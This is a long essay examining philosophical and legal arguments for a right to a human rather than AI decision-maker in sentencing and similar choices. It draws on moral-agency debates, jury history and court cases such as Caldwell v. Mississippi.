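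Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. They value juries because jurors respond to the act of judging as human beings and not as officials, which makes the legal system acknowledge the human cost of judgement even when a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict. They conclude that the system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their case doesn't rest on jurors knowing right from wrong better than judges do, and they don't think that role-reversibility was the historical reason for juries.

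The argument from role-reversibility depends largely on what it means to say that the decider "could" change places with the person affected. An immigration judge may have no chance of being deported herself, yet she decides whether an asylum applicant must leave the country. If role-reversibility requires a real chance of changing places, she fails the requirement as much as a machine does. If it requires only that she might have been born in the applicant's country, it adds little to Susienka's appeal to vulnerability, which already covers sharing a human life and its dangers. The idea of self-government doesn't help the applicant either, because other people set the limits that the judge applies to him.

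Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects more generally that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that it may be necessary for those ends only while judges are human. For example, the thought of ending up in the dock might discourage judges from treating other people more harshly than they would want to be treated. If a machine had no tendency towards such harshness, a court could provide the same protection without a judge who risked being put on trial.

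Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. But some mercy looks quite easy to automate. Tasioulas points out that legal rules can contain mercy, for instance when sentencing guidelines treat an offender's repentance as a reason for leniency. A machine could apply such a guideline, so the claim is more plausible for mercy that no rule requires. The judge in the twelve-year case shows no mercy, so the defendant in the machine's courtroom loses at most the chance of it. Still, pleading with someone who might relent is different from pleading with something that can't, even when the plea fails.

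### Where the arguments part company

Each argument protects people whom another leaves out. The asylum applicant gains little from role-reversibility, but he can appeal to Tasioulas's reciprocity among human beings, since the law expects him to follow reasons too. Tasioulas's values don't easily cover a newborn in intensive care, because they presuppose someone who can follow reasons. Susienka's concern for vulnerability covers the newborn, but Susienka's first premise doesn't, because it entitles people to recognition respect because they are moral agents. Susienka could fix this by extending that respect to every human being, as Ryan does for gravely ill infants, or by letting the parents ask for reasons on the child's behalf.

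The arguments also differ in what they require of the judge. A lazy juror who votes guilty to get home early is as role-reversible as a careful one, because either could have been the defendant, but the lazy juror fails the defendant by both Susienka's standard and Tasioulas's. A wise and just angel who could never go to prison would easily meet Tasioulas's standard but would not be role-reversible. Susienka would probably hesitate over the angel, because on Susienka's account shared vulnerability helps people both to judge well and to convey respect sincerely.

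Role-reversibility can therefore fail without the other arguments failing. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, one of its critics, still opposes AI judges for a different reason. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that even an AI system that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than on the kind of rationale that a valid judicial decision needs. This is close to Tasioulas's worry about explanations of the wrong kind.

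Tasioulas's argument could also hold if Susienka's fails, because it starts from what the law requires of people and doesn't need the idea of recognition respect. Susienka's is less able to stand alone, because without something like reciprocity a sceptic has little reason to accept the third premise. If machines became moral agents, Tasioulas would no longer object to them, and Susienka's only remaining question would be whether people should pass their duties to an agent outside the relationships that create those duties. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still object unless the machines could also be imprisoned.

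### Could the messenger supply the respect?

Susienka wants the same person to make the decision and communicate it. Suppose an insurer's machine refuses to pay for a woman's transplant, and a nurse who has looked after her for months sits down and tells her. The nurse knows about her children and her fears. If the woman needs somebody to see her as a person, the nurse does this far better than even a conscientious claims reviewer who had only read her file. If she had to choose between them, she might well choose the nurse.

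The best reply is that recognition respect has to show in the decision itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of respecting the fact that someone feels a certain way, which means giving that feeling appropriate weight in one's own decisions. The nurse weighs the woman's fear in deciding when to tell her and how long to stay, but she can't weigh it in the transplant decision, because that decision isn't hers. The woman may therefore get no respect in the decision that could kill her, even if everyone she meets respects her.

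A similar case without machines supports this reply. If a king signed death warrants without reading them but sent each prisoner a kind and attentive chaplain, the prisoners would still have a complaint against the king, and nothing the chaplain did could answer it. The king could have read the warrants, whereas the machine has neglected nothing, so in the machine's case the complaint is against the people who gave it the job. They could have given it to someone who would have read the file.

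The reply doesn't support everything Susienka asks for. Appeal judges often send out their rulings in writing, and a team of cancer specialists may agree on a treatment that only one of them explains to the patient. Neither practice seems disrespectful. It is probably enough that the messenger can tell the person affected who made the decision, and that the decider would be willing to explain it.

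### Could the designers answer for the decision?

The people behind the machine don't seem able to stand in for the decider any more than the nurse can. Like the official who bought the sentencing machine, the insurance executive who bought this one can explain the purchase but not why the machine refused this woman. Tasioulas calls such answerability "distal", meaning remote from the particular case. A human reviewer who had refused her with her file open on the desk would owe her in particular an answer about that decision.

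In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argued that a machine's decisions do have reasons. People build them in before any case begins, when they choose the machine's training data, the facts it takes into account and the purpose it serves. Huq called the apparent absence of reasons "something of an optical illusion". Building them in early also commits the state to general rules and makes it harder for officials to adjust their reasons afterwards. The state often gives no reasons anyway. The US Supreme Court turns down appeals without explaining why, and trial judges reject objections to evidence for reasons they might struggle to put into words. Huq did not want machines to take over the courts entirely, and thought them unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. But he based that view on what the technology could do, so it does not apply under the equal-accuracy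 assumption.

Huq applies this to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells. Taylor lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. For Huq, the main question is whether the system that classified her was flawed, and a single error does not settle that. Criminal courts also convict some innocent people, and the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt allows for this. Auditing and improving the whole system should do more good than having people review its decisions one at a time, which might well add errors.

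Huq may be right about the best way to reduce errors. But even if the system had been flawless and the decision to refuse Taylor correct, she could still have wanted someone to answer to her for it. The law already separates responsibility for a general rule from responsibility for applying it to a particular person. A legislature answers for a sentencing range of eight to fifteen years, but a judge still has to decide where in that range a defendant belongs, because the legislators couldn't have decided that for a man they had never heard of.

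Designers could narrow the gap. Suppose the sentencing machine's engineers write a rule that takes six months off the sentence of anyone with a young child at home. They can truthfully tell the defendant that they thought about fathers like him and decided how much their children should count. This is a better answer than some judges would give, and it would be enough for a parking fine. But they can't tell him that anyone considered whether the rule gave the right result in his case and stood by the answer. If the lack of individual judgement matters, it also counts against mandatory sentences, which legislatures fix in much the same way without a computer. Defenders of the claim should probably accept that, because it would be strange to object to a rigid formula only when a machine applies it.

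### Judging a person by statistics

Susienka also objects that machines judge by statistics, which turns people into "kinds" without individuality. One example comes from Nassim JafariNaimi, who discusses a well-known puzzle about dropping a fat man into the path of a runaway trolley to save other people. We learn only his weight. JafariNaimi suggests replacing him with "my fat teenage brother", and the proposal to drop him immediately looks inhuman.

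Huq doubts that this separates machines from people. Good human judgement often depends on generalisations too. A judge who expects a man with a steady job and a family to stay out of trouble is relying on what she believes about such men. A machine can use evidence about the individual if someone supplies it, and the one in the second courtroom has the defendant's whole file. Susienka also goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A patient who learns that 95 out of 100 people with her condition survive an operation has learned something useful about her own prospects.

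Huq is more interested in the complaint that a statistical judgement would have been the same even if the facts about the person had been different. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because of the odds, while a friend believes it because she sees it. If the screen had been another colour, only the friend would have believed something different. If it turned out not to be blue, her mistake would probably need explaining, but the owner's would not. A court that convicted a man because nine-tenths of some group were guilty would be in the owner's position. It would have convicted him even if he had done nothing, so its verdicts would give him no incentive to obey the law. Huq grants that this weakens deterrence, but answers that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's. Most official uses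 of machine learning are predictions anyway, such as whether someone will reoffend on bail, and Huq sees no obvious objection to basing these on evidence about whole populations.

The point about deterrence seems hasty, since anyone facing punishment has an obvious interest in whether their punishment depends on what they did. But the convicted man's complaint is about the evidence, and he could equally make it against twelve thoughtful jurors who convicted him based on the odds. He would have no such complaint against a machine that weighed witness testimony.

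Susienka's argument would be stronger without the claim that machines ignore the individual. A machine might know more about the defendant than any judge could, but still nobody would have asked whether twelve years in prison was the right thing to do to him. JafariNaimi's example supports this narrower complaint, because someone who knew the fat man's whole life story could still think of him as a convenient weight. A judge who relies on a generalisation has to decide whether to apply it to the defendant in front of her, and he can ask her why she thought he was like the others.

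## Could an AI system own a decision?

The arguments so far assume that the sentencing machine cannot do what a conscientious judge does. This is easier to accept of a machine that only reads a file and produces a number than of AI systems in 2026, which give reasons for their conclusions and work through long tasks on their own. In a third imagined courtroom, an AI agent spends two days on the defendant's file, questions both lawyers, and asks the defendant about his daughter. It settles on twelve years, writes that her age counted against a longer sentence, and answers him when he asks why he didn't get ten.

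From the outside, this agent does most of what owning a decision involves, but Susienka would say that this appearance is misleading. Susienka accepts that AI systems are agents in a rudimentary sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take up moral responsibility. Susienka sees no reason to expect that the newer, more independent systems will become capable of self-reflection or of recognising anyone, and relies here on two earlier papers, one about weapons and one about attempts to build ethics into machines.

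### Judgement without a rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. Their first objection is that machines follow instructions, so a machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could turn moral judgement into a complete list of principles, and nobody can write such a list. The philosopher John McDowell had argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. For example, a rule that takes six months off a sentence when the defendant has a young child at home would also help a father who has been beating the child. A court could add an exception, but some later case would need another.

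Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgement requires. It might be the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts on particular cases until they fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It might also be the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, or experiences with a particular felt quality. Purves and colleagues hold that machines cannot have any of these, even in principle.

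John Danaher replied on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) that the first premise overlooks machine learning. A system that learns from a large set of cases can arrive at principles that no programmer wrote down. It still runs on instructions, but they are instructions for learning from examples, not for sentencing fathers. Developers build today's leading AI systems this way, and these systems can handle the case of the violent father without a rule for it. The weapons that Purves and colleagues had in mind were also much narrower. They could not play a quiz game, diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms, or pass for a human in conversation, whereas a single AI system in 2026 can do all three.

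Purves and colleagues admitted that their premises might be false, but insisted that, if true, they held "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". That is the scope of the claim, not a reason to believe it. The premise about rules now looks false. If machines lack moral judgement, the better explanation is that they lack experience.

### Must a moral agent be conscious?

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent. They cannot make the robot conscious, so it will never feel anything. Semler argues that they could still succeed in principle, because a moral agent needs four capacities that don't depend on feeling: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding why something is right or wrong.

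The robot would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. To respond to moral reasons, the robot must also notice the relevant facts, count them for or against an action, and decide differently if the facts differ. To show understanding, it must be able to explain a verdict in its own words and extend the explanation to a similar case.

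A court could check for much of this in the third courtroom. It could remove the daughter from the file and see whether the sentence changed, or replace her with an elderly mother who depends on the defendant and see whether the agent treated the two alike. Semler doesn't claim that any existing system qualifies, and passing these tests would not prove that one did. If a lawyer could get the agent to reduce the sentence from twelve years to nine by rearranging the file, and the agent then defended nine as fluently as twelve, neither figure would be its considered judgement. Judges are inconsistent too, but a judge who noticed herself doing this would think she had a mistake to correct.

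This is also where Semler's argument is weakest. The case of the cold judge suggested that owning a decision requires caring about it, and that feelings matter mainly as evidence of care. Semler's robot could therefore own a decision if it could care. Semler argues that desires need not involve feeling, since someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard usually feels nothing. But caring whether a man spends twelve years in prison is very different from wanting a marker. The cold judge has presumably lost things that mattered to her, even if she is calm today. It is much less clear that something that had never felt anything could care about anyone, though nobody has shown that it could not.

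### Acting for the right reasons

In their second objection, Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might do the right thing every time. They argue that it still could not do so for the right reasons, because it cannot act for reasons at all. On one account, a person who acts for a reason has something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the action. On another, the fact strikes the person as salient when they think about acting. Purves and colleagues think machines have neither attitude.

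They compare the machine to two soldiers who both keep to the laws of war. One is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations, and the other is a racist who kills only legitimate targets but does it out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to fight. Similarly, the defendant would have a serious complaint if a judge gave him twelve years because she despised men of his race, even though a fair judge would have given him the same sentence.

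But the racist acts for bad reasons, whereas the machine is supposed to have none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues from this difference that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. A defendant could reason the same way. The equal-accuracy assumption makes the sentences equal but not the motives behind them, so a defendant who chooses a human judge risks contempt for a chance of respect. If the agent in the third courtroom has no reasons of its own, it can show him neither, and a man whom judges have treated with contempt before might sensibly prefer that.

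Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, goes further and calls the argument unsound. Purves and colleagues claim only that there is a strong reason not to use such machines, and that much better results could outweigh it. Danaher describes a case where they might. A well-meaning soldier chooses the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine does so 5 per cent of the time.

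Even without that trade-off, this objection depends on what machines can do. Semler describes an agent that believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps the stranger because of that belief and desire. If a machine could have and act on such beliefs and desires without consciousness, it would be acting for a moral reason.

### A life behind the words

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues from the nature of ethics and says little about how machines work. His main example is Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam enters the details into an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts with astounding accuracy. He does what it recommends and sleeps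 well that night.

Sparrow finds Adam's thinking shallow, though nobody would say that of a man who uses an app to calculate mortgage interest or follows a good mechanic's advice about his car. Anyone could do the calculation, but the decision about the father is a problem for Adam in particular, and if he regrets it, his remorse will be about what *he* decided. Sparrow takes this view of ethics from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. On this view, a machine's decisions are not decisions *for* the machine, since we can't make sense of guilt ruining its life or forgiveness transforming it.

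Sparrow also argues that the weight of a moral claim depends partly on who makes it. The same sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal on a tea towel. People with moral authority stand behind their words, and their lives show that they understand what they are talking about. Listeners also rely on faces, eyes and tone of voice to tell sincerity from glibness. In Sparrow's view, machines lack the lives and bodies needed to give moral claims this weight.

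This fits moral advice better than it fits judging. A defendant knows almost nothing about his judge's life, and her sentence binds him because of her office. If she sent her reasons in writing, he wouldn't even see her face. But she does have a life, and people could learn from it whether she means what she says. If she preached mercy in court but threw her own son out of the house for a first offence, she would lose some of her authority.

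An AI agent might come to own its decisions in a similar way. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* is about agents that run for long periods, remember past dealings and adapt to them. If such an agent passed sentences for ten years and corrected its mistakes, people could judge it by that record. But the court could copy it into a thousand courtrooms or replace it overnight. If evidence emerges five years after a sentence that a witness exaggerated, the agent that passed it may no longer exist, and its replacement would have no more reason than a new judge to treat the sentence as its own. A court could fix part of this problem by keeping one agent in service, so the problem comes from how people run these systems rather than from a limit on what a machine could be.

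Remorse is harder to give an AI system. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes err, so engineers should make them able to interpret human blame and respond to it. A sentencing agent could do the same by reviewing its earlier cases after an angry appeal. Sparrow would not count this as remorse, because no output could settle whether it matched anything inside the machine. If people cannot tell real remorse from false, Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to attribute remorse at all. That conclusion is doubtful, since a man whose illness has frozen his face and voice may still be sorry for what he did. Sparrow can answer that people understand the man's remorse because they know how human beings usually express it, but this only explains how people recognise remorse and doesn't show that a machine could have none.

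Sparrow makes his claim "for the foreseeable future" but struggles to imagine that machines could *ever* feel remorse. He allows that they might come to count as persons through their expressions and their place in people's daily lives, though it would then be unclear whether they were still machines. So this reason for requiring a human could also stop applying, but through years of living with people rather than a better test score. Purves and colleagues concede the bare possibility of a machine with human moral judgement and expect it to raise troubling questions. One problem would be that if sentencing someone could haunt such a machine, people could harm it by making it pass thousands of sentences.

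### Shared vulnerability

Susienka adds that AI systems have no bodies, or have bodies that differ from ours in important ways, and that they don't share the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. Pope Leo XIV (2026) made a similar point on 30 October 2026 in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. Quoting his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, he said that AI systems do not go through joy and pain or know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean.

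Vulnerability could matter because people learn from it. A judge who has feared for her own child may better understand what the defendant's daughter will go through. But this is a claim about ability, and the equal-accuracy assumption already rules out any effect of that understanding on the sentence. A judge who has never been poor or ill also has to learn about poverty and illness by listening and reading, which an AI system can do too.

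Vulnerability could also matter because a human judge shares it with the defendant. He might want the person who sentences him to twelve years in prison to be someone for whom twelve years are a large part of the only life she has. Greater intelligence would not give a machine that, and limiting the machine's lifespan would hardly help. The wish is understandable, but it is less clear that ignoring it is disrespectful. A male obstetrician can take a woman's labour pains entirely seriously, although he will never have them. If the defendant is *owed* a judge who shares his condition, the reason must lie in what human beings owe one another.

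### A capable machine with no obligations to us

Susienka suggests such a reason in a fallback argument. Even if AI systems could bear the moral weight of a decision, people would still have to ask whether they should hand the duty to an agent that lacks the obligations people have to one another.

The defendant's dignity does little to support this. Every moral agent must respect dignity in Kant's sense, so a machine that became a moral agent would owe the defendant respect just as the judge does, and we are supposing that it could show him that respect. But it would lack a place in the community whose members depend on each other. Purves and Jenkins, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, make a comparable argument with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They trace part of people's aversion to autonomous weapons to a contract between human combatants, to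 which a machine is not a party.

If the relevant community is the state, the fallback implies that a small country wrongs its defendants by borrowing a judge from abroad, and that an asylum applicant, who is not yet a member, has no claim to a human judge. Both problems disappear if the community is humanity, but the fallback's defenders must then explain why being human matters when the machine can do everything a good human judge does.

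The best explanation may be that some duties can't be delegated, which is why someone who pays a charming stranger to visit a friend in hospital still lets the friend down. People are at each other's mercy throughout their lives, as patients, defendants and children, and they may share a duty to face one another at the worst moments.

If the fallback rests on membership, it protects the defendant less than the original argument did, which Susienka might not welcome. A community could release its members from a duty they owe only to one another, just as the patient can tell her friend to send the stranger, but a majority cannot waive a defendant's dignity for him. Susienka also thinks that people degrade their own dignity when they hand such decisions over, and could appeal to dignity in that way instead. But those people would be wronging themselves, which gives the defendant no complaint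 of his own.

Membership can also change. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities confer for practical purposes and can split up. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when the owner is out of reach. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that has kept a small community's history and taught its children for generations, until people feel they have duties towards it. It would be odd to tell that community that the system had no part in any of its obligations.

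But giving something a legal status doesn't give it the abilities it needs to own a decision. A court can hold a ship liable for a collision, but nobody thinks the ship can answer for it. If a legislature made the sentencing agent a legal person with its own insurance, the defendant would still lack a decider who owned his sentence.

Pope Leo told the October meeting that machines are "tools, not persons". Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes his warning that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaves people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". *A Pragmatic View* recommends legal personhood partly to give victims someone to sue when an AI agent has outlived its owner or nobody can trace one. Both could be right about different cases. An ownerless agent may leave victims with no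 human to sue, but a sentencing agent belongs to the state, and a minister could use its legal personhood to deflect complaints.

The Pope also said that certain decisions must never be delegated. But for decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, he then asked for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", and a supervisor can oversee a criminal sentence without having decided it.

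## Did courts ask for this before there were machines?

Judges and jurors looked for ways to avoid owning their decisions long before anyone could hand one to a machine. In twelfth-century England they could leave the verdict to an ordeal by cold water or hot iron, which Gallanis describes in *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial*. Officials lowered a suspect into a pit of water and judged him guilty if he floated, in the belief that the water had rejected him. Or they had him carry red-hot iron, then unwrapped his hand three days later to see whether the burn had festered. A priest prayed over the water or iron and asked God to judge. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a general council of the Church, forbade priests to bless ordeals, on the grounds that bloodshed would pollute the clergy. The English king's judges turned instead to sworn men of the neighbourhood, who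 became the jury.

The ordeal is probably the nearest thing in legal history to the machine in the second courtroom, since it produced a verdict that no human being had reached. But people who believed in it thought the verdict belonged to God, who was a better judge than any human. Henry II had doubts, and in 1176 he ordered people accused of murder to leave the realm even if they had passed the ordeal by water. The legal historian S.F.C. Milsom wrote that once the ordeal had ended, men "with their own souls to worry about" had to swear to a defendant's guilt themselves.

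### Jurors who feared for their souls

James Whitman, a legal historian at Yale, thinks this worry explains why a jury must acquit unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In History News Network's *What Are the Origins of “Reasonable Doubt”?*, a summary of his 2008 book, Whitman argues that the rule began as a protection for the jurors, though nearly everyone takes it to be a protection for the accused.

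A judge in a capital case took part in a killing, and anyone who convicted an innocent person might be committing a mortal sin. Theologians taught that the safer way in cases of doubt was not to act, so a doubtful judge had to refuse to judge. English jurors heard similar warnings, and a scrupulous juror can nearly always find something to doubt. In 1785 the moralist William Paley complained of juries who would not condemn anyone while "the minutest possibility of his innocence" remained. According to Whitman, judges at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, tried to make convicting easier for such jurors by telling them that only a *reasonable* doubt had to stop them.

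Whitman says that procedures like this provide "moral comfort", and contrasts them with procedures for finding out what happened. Some of the comforting procedures moved the responsibility to somebody else. Medieval jurors, for example, could find the bare facts and leave the judge to pronounce the defendant guilty. Others let the judge deny that he was doing anything. Augustine, whose melancholy soldier regretted even justified killing, told judges that when a man dies justly, "it is the law that kills him, not you". An official who says that the system produced the sentence makes much the same excuse.

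Gallanis admires Whitman's book but disagrees with parts of it. He thinks that ordeals gave people moral comfort but also settled real questions of fact. In Norfolk in 1198, a woman accused of homicide passed the ordeal, and the jury then reported a rumour that three men had done the killing, so its members can't have been certain of her guilt beforehand. He also doubts Whitman's explanation of why the instruction appears in the 1780s. Whitman points to the American Revolution, which stopped Britain from sending convicts to the colonies and so raised the stakes of a conviction. But Britain replaced transportation with hard labour and prison, neither of which sheds blood. The printed reports of Old Bailey trials also became much fuller at about that time, so judges may have been giving the instruction for years before anyone wrote it down. Gallanis suspects that the growing role of lawyers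 was part of the reason the instruction appeared.

*Changing Language, Unchanging Standard* (Shapiro, 2009) traces the rule to older talk of a "satisfied conscience" and "moral certainty", which drew in part on both Enlightenment thought and Christian teaching. It seems safest to agree with Gallanis that the rule protected both the juror and the accused, and that nobody has shown which purpose came first.

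Even if Whitman is right about everything, his history gives Susienka only part of what she needs. It shows that for centuries people thought a judgement stayed with whoever had made it. But the juror feared for his own soul, and nobody seems to have thought that the prisoner had a right to a juror who felt this fear, even though the prisoner could benefit from it. Legal History Blog's *Pillsbury on Whitman, The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2010) reports a suggestion that the old "fear and trembling" might be useful in American courts today, given how readily they impose long prison terms. The hope is presumably that fearful judges would impose shorter sentences, which concerns results rather than the prisoner's rights.

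Whitman gives a similar explanation for the rule that juries must be unanimous. Chakravarti, in *AI is showing up in court cases*, quotes his view that it lets the twelve "share the heavy moral responsibility for judgment." But when twelve men could not agree, early courts sometimes kept summoning others until they had twelve who did. A writer at Good Authority, a political science site, asks whether that was really a requirement of unanimity, since the dissenters dropped out.

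Unanimity also works against this sharing of the burden. Unlike a member of a panel that decides by majority, a juror can't say that the result would have been the same without their vote, because any one of the twelve could have stopped the conviction. Each juror may feel less burdened than a judge sitting alone, but has a better claim to own the verdict than most members of a divided panel.

Firing squads lighten the burden more crudely. When Utah executed Ronnie Lee Gardner in 2010, five officers fired at him, and one of their rifles held a blank to leave each of them unsure whether they had fired a live round. The doubt may be slight, since a practised shooter can often feel the weaker recoil of a blank. Some squads don't use blanks at all. South Carolina gave live rounds to all three members of the squad that carried out its first such execution in 2025. Walzer defended the blanks, but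 a firing squad only carries out a decision, and it's less obvious that anyone should offer the same relief to the jurors who make it.

### "Your job is reviewable"

A Mississippi jury found Bobby Caldwell guilty of murder for shooting the owner of a small grocery store while robbing it. The jurors then had to choose between death and life in prison. His lawyers asked for mercy, telling the jurors that his life was in their hands and that this was "an awesome responsibility". The prosecutor called that unfair, because the defence knew "that your decision is not the final decision", since the state's supreme court would automatically review a death sentence. When the defence objected, the trial judge agreed with the prosecutor in front of the jury and said the jurors needed to know about the review so that they would not be confused. The jurors chose death, and the state supreme court split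 four to four, which left the sentence standing.

In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence by a vote of five to three. It held that a state cannot rest a death sentence on the decision of people it has led to believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere. This is very close to a rule that whoever decides must own the decision. The Court's reasons matter, though, because a court could demand ownership to get better decisions, to respect the defendant's dignity, or both.

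Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, gave four reasons. First, the appeal judges could not take over the responsibility the jurors were being invited to give up. Those judges would never see Caldwell or hear his witnesses, they would presume that the jury had been right, and they had no power to show mercy. Second, jurors who weren't convinced that he should die might still vote for death to express their disgust, counting on someone else to correct them. Third, only a death sentence would go to the higher court, so a juror who wanted others to decide had to vote for death. Fourth, jurors are ordinary people who face a very uncomfortable choice in an unfamiliar place, and many would be glad to hear that the most senior judges in the state were going to make it for them.

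All four are reasons to expect more mistakes, especially death sentences that a careful jury would not have passed. The Court also relied on reliability when it vacated the sentence. It could not say that the prosecutor's argument had made no difference, so it could not trust the result as far as the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments requires. The equal-accuracy assumption removes this concern, and a sentencing machine has no wish to avoid an uncomfortable choice anyway.

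But Marshall also warned, twice, that the state might execute a man without anyone having determined that he ought to die. That complaint would be serious even if death were the right sentence, and it is very like the complaint of the defendant in the second courtroom. The majority never said that Caldwell deserved to live, and according to the dissent he already had four convictions for crimes involving violence or the threat of it. Marshall used the warning to support his argument about bias and unreliability, so it would be an exaggeration to call *Caldwell* a decision about respect. Still, he seems to have minded the missing judgement for its own sake.

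Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the majority had made far too much of a few remarks. The prosecutor had gone on to tell the jurors that deciding the facts was their job alone, and Rehnquist took the whole speech to mean only that they were not *solely* responsible, which was true. He also denied that a capital jury has to feel merciful emotions, and pointed out that much of the Court's case law had tried to keep emotion out of sentencing. He and the majority may not have disagreed much on that point. Marshall asked for jurors who recognised the gravity of their task, and the cold judge, who understands the sentence but feels nothing, might meet that standard.

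*Caldwell* is easier to reconcile with the older comforts than it first appears. An eighteenth-century juror could convict with a clear conscience if he had first made sure he had no reasonable doubt, so his comfort depended on judging carefully. The comfort offered to the Mississippi jurors didn't require careful judgement, or perhaps any judgement at all. A legal system can reasonably comfort people who carry a heavy responsibility, provided that the comfort doesn't let them avoid exercising it, and ownership as defined earlier requires no more than that.

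Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote Marshall needed, wrote separately that the remarks were wrong because they were misleading, and that a state could give jurors accurate information about appeals. A year later, in *Moore v. Blackburn* (1986), the Court declined to hear a prisoner's similar complaint, over Marshall's dissent, though a refusal to hear a case settles nothing about the law. Later rulings narrowed the rule. In *Dugger v. Adams* (1989), the Court required a prisoner to show that the jury had heard a false account of its role under local law. In *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), it upheld a death sentence even though the jurors had learned that another jury had already condemned the same man, because nobody had misled them about their own role. It had also ruled in *Clemons v. Mississippi* (1990) that a state appeal court could sometimes save a flawed death sentence by reweighing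 the aggravating and mitigating factors itself, which is hard to reconcile with Marshall's view that such courts are "wholly ill-suited" to the task.

The surviving rule mainly prohibits misleading jurors about where responsibility lies. It doesn't require a state to give that responsibility to any particular decision-maker. If a legislature openly gave capital sentencing to a machine, there would be no jury to mislead, and a prisoner who objected would do better to cite an older case.

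### Sentences that take no account of the person

In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws because juries were applying them arbitrarily. North Carolina responded by making the death sentence automatic for first-degree murder. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) the Court struck down that law too, by five votes to four. The three justices who wrote the main opinion noted that American juries had often refused to convict plainly guilty people when death would follow automatically. They also objected that such a law took no account of anything about the convicted person except the crime. They thought this treated the condemned as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass", which respect for humanity did not allow.

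*Woodson* relies more on respect than *Caldwell* does, and it fits the earlier suggestion that anyone who objects to machine sentencing should also object to mandatory sentences. But according to the opinion, the North Carolina law was wrong because it ignored the person's character and history. The machine in the second courtroom has the defendant's whole file and gives his history its proper weight. If *Woodson* requires only that the process consider the individual, the machine may well satisfy it.

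The best reason to think *Woodson* requires more is its mention of "compassionate or mitigating factors", which *Caldwell* quotes. Compassion sounds like something only a person could have. But the justices may have meant only facts that count in the prisoner's favour, and in 1976 they had no reason to ask whether something other than a person could weigh them.

*Woodson* also applies only to the death penalty. The main opinion treated individual sentencing for lesser punishments as good policy, not a constitutional duty, and in *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991) the Court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine. American law requires someone to consider the particular defendant before imposing a death sentence, but it lets a legislature make life without parole automatic for a crime.

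### A prison run for profit

The clearest legal precedent for Susienka's claim concerns a private prison rather than judging. In 2004 Israel's parliament authorised one privately managed prison near Beersheba, for up to 800 inmates. The company's staff could use reasonable force and search prisoners, and its governor could hold a prisoner in isolation for up to 48 hours. State officials would closely monitor the staff and governor. The government expected the company to run the prison at lower cost than the state could and to give prisoners better living conditions.

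In *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), the Israeli Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down a law allowing a privately run prison, before the prison had opened. Its president, Dorit Beinisch, accepted that nobody had proved that private prisons treat inmates worse, and decided the case on the assumption that they do not. This is similar to assuming that a machine decides as accurately as a human. She still found that a prisoner in a private prison suffers a greater violation of his liberty than one in a state prison, even if they serve the same term and receive the same treatment.

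Beinisch reasoned that a state may imprison someone only to serve an essential public interest, so it matters whether the people running the prison act mainly for the public or mainly for profit. She also found that the arrangement violated prisoners' dignity by turning them into a means of making money, regardless of how any prisoner felt about it. Medina, in *Constitutional Limits to Privatization*, quotes her calling this "an objective violation" of their right. Justice Edmond Levy, who dissented, thought the state had only exchanged its powers of management for powers of supervision, and wanted to see how the prison turned out.

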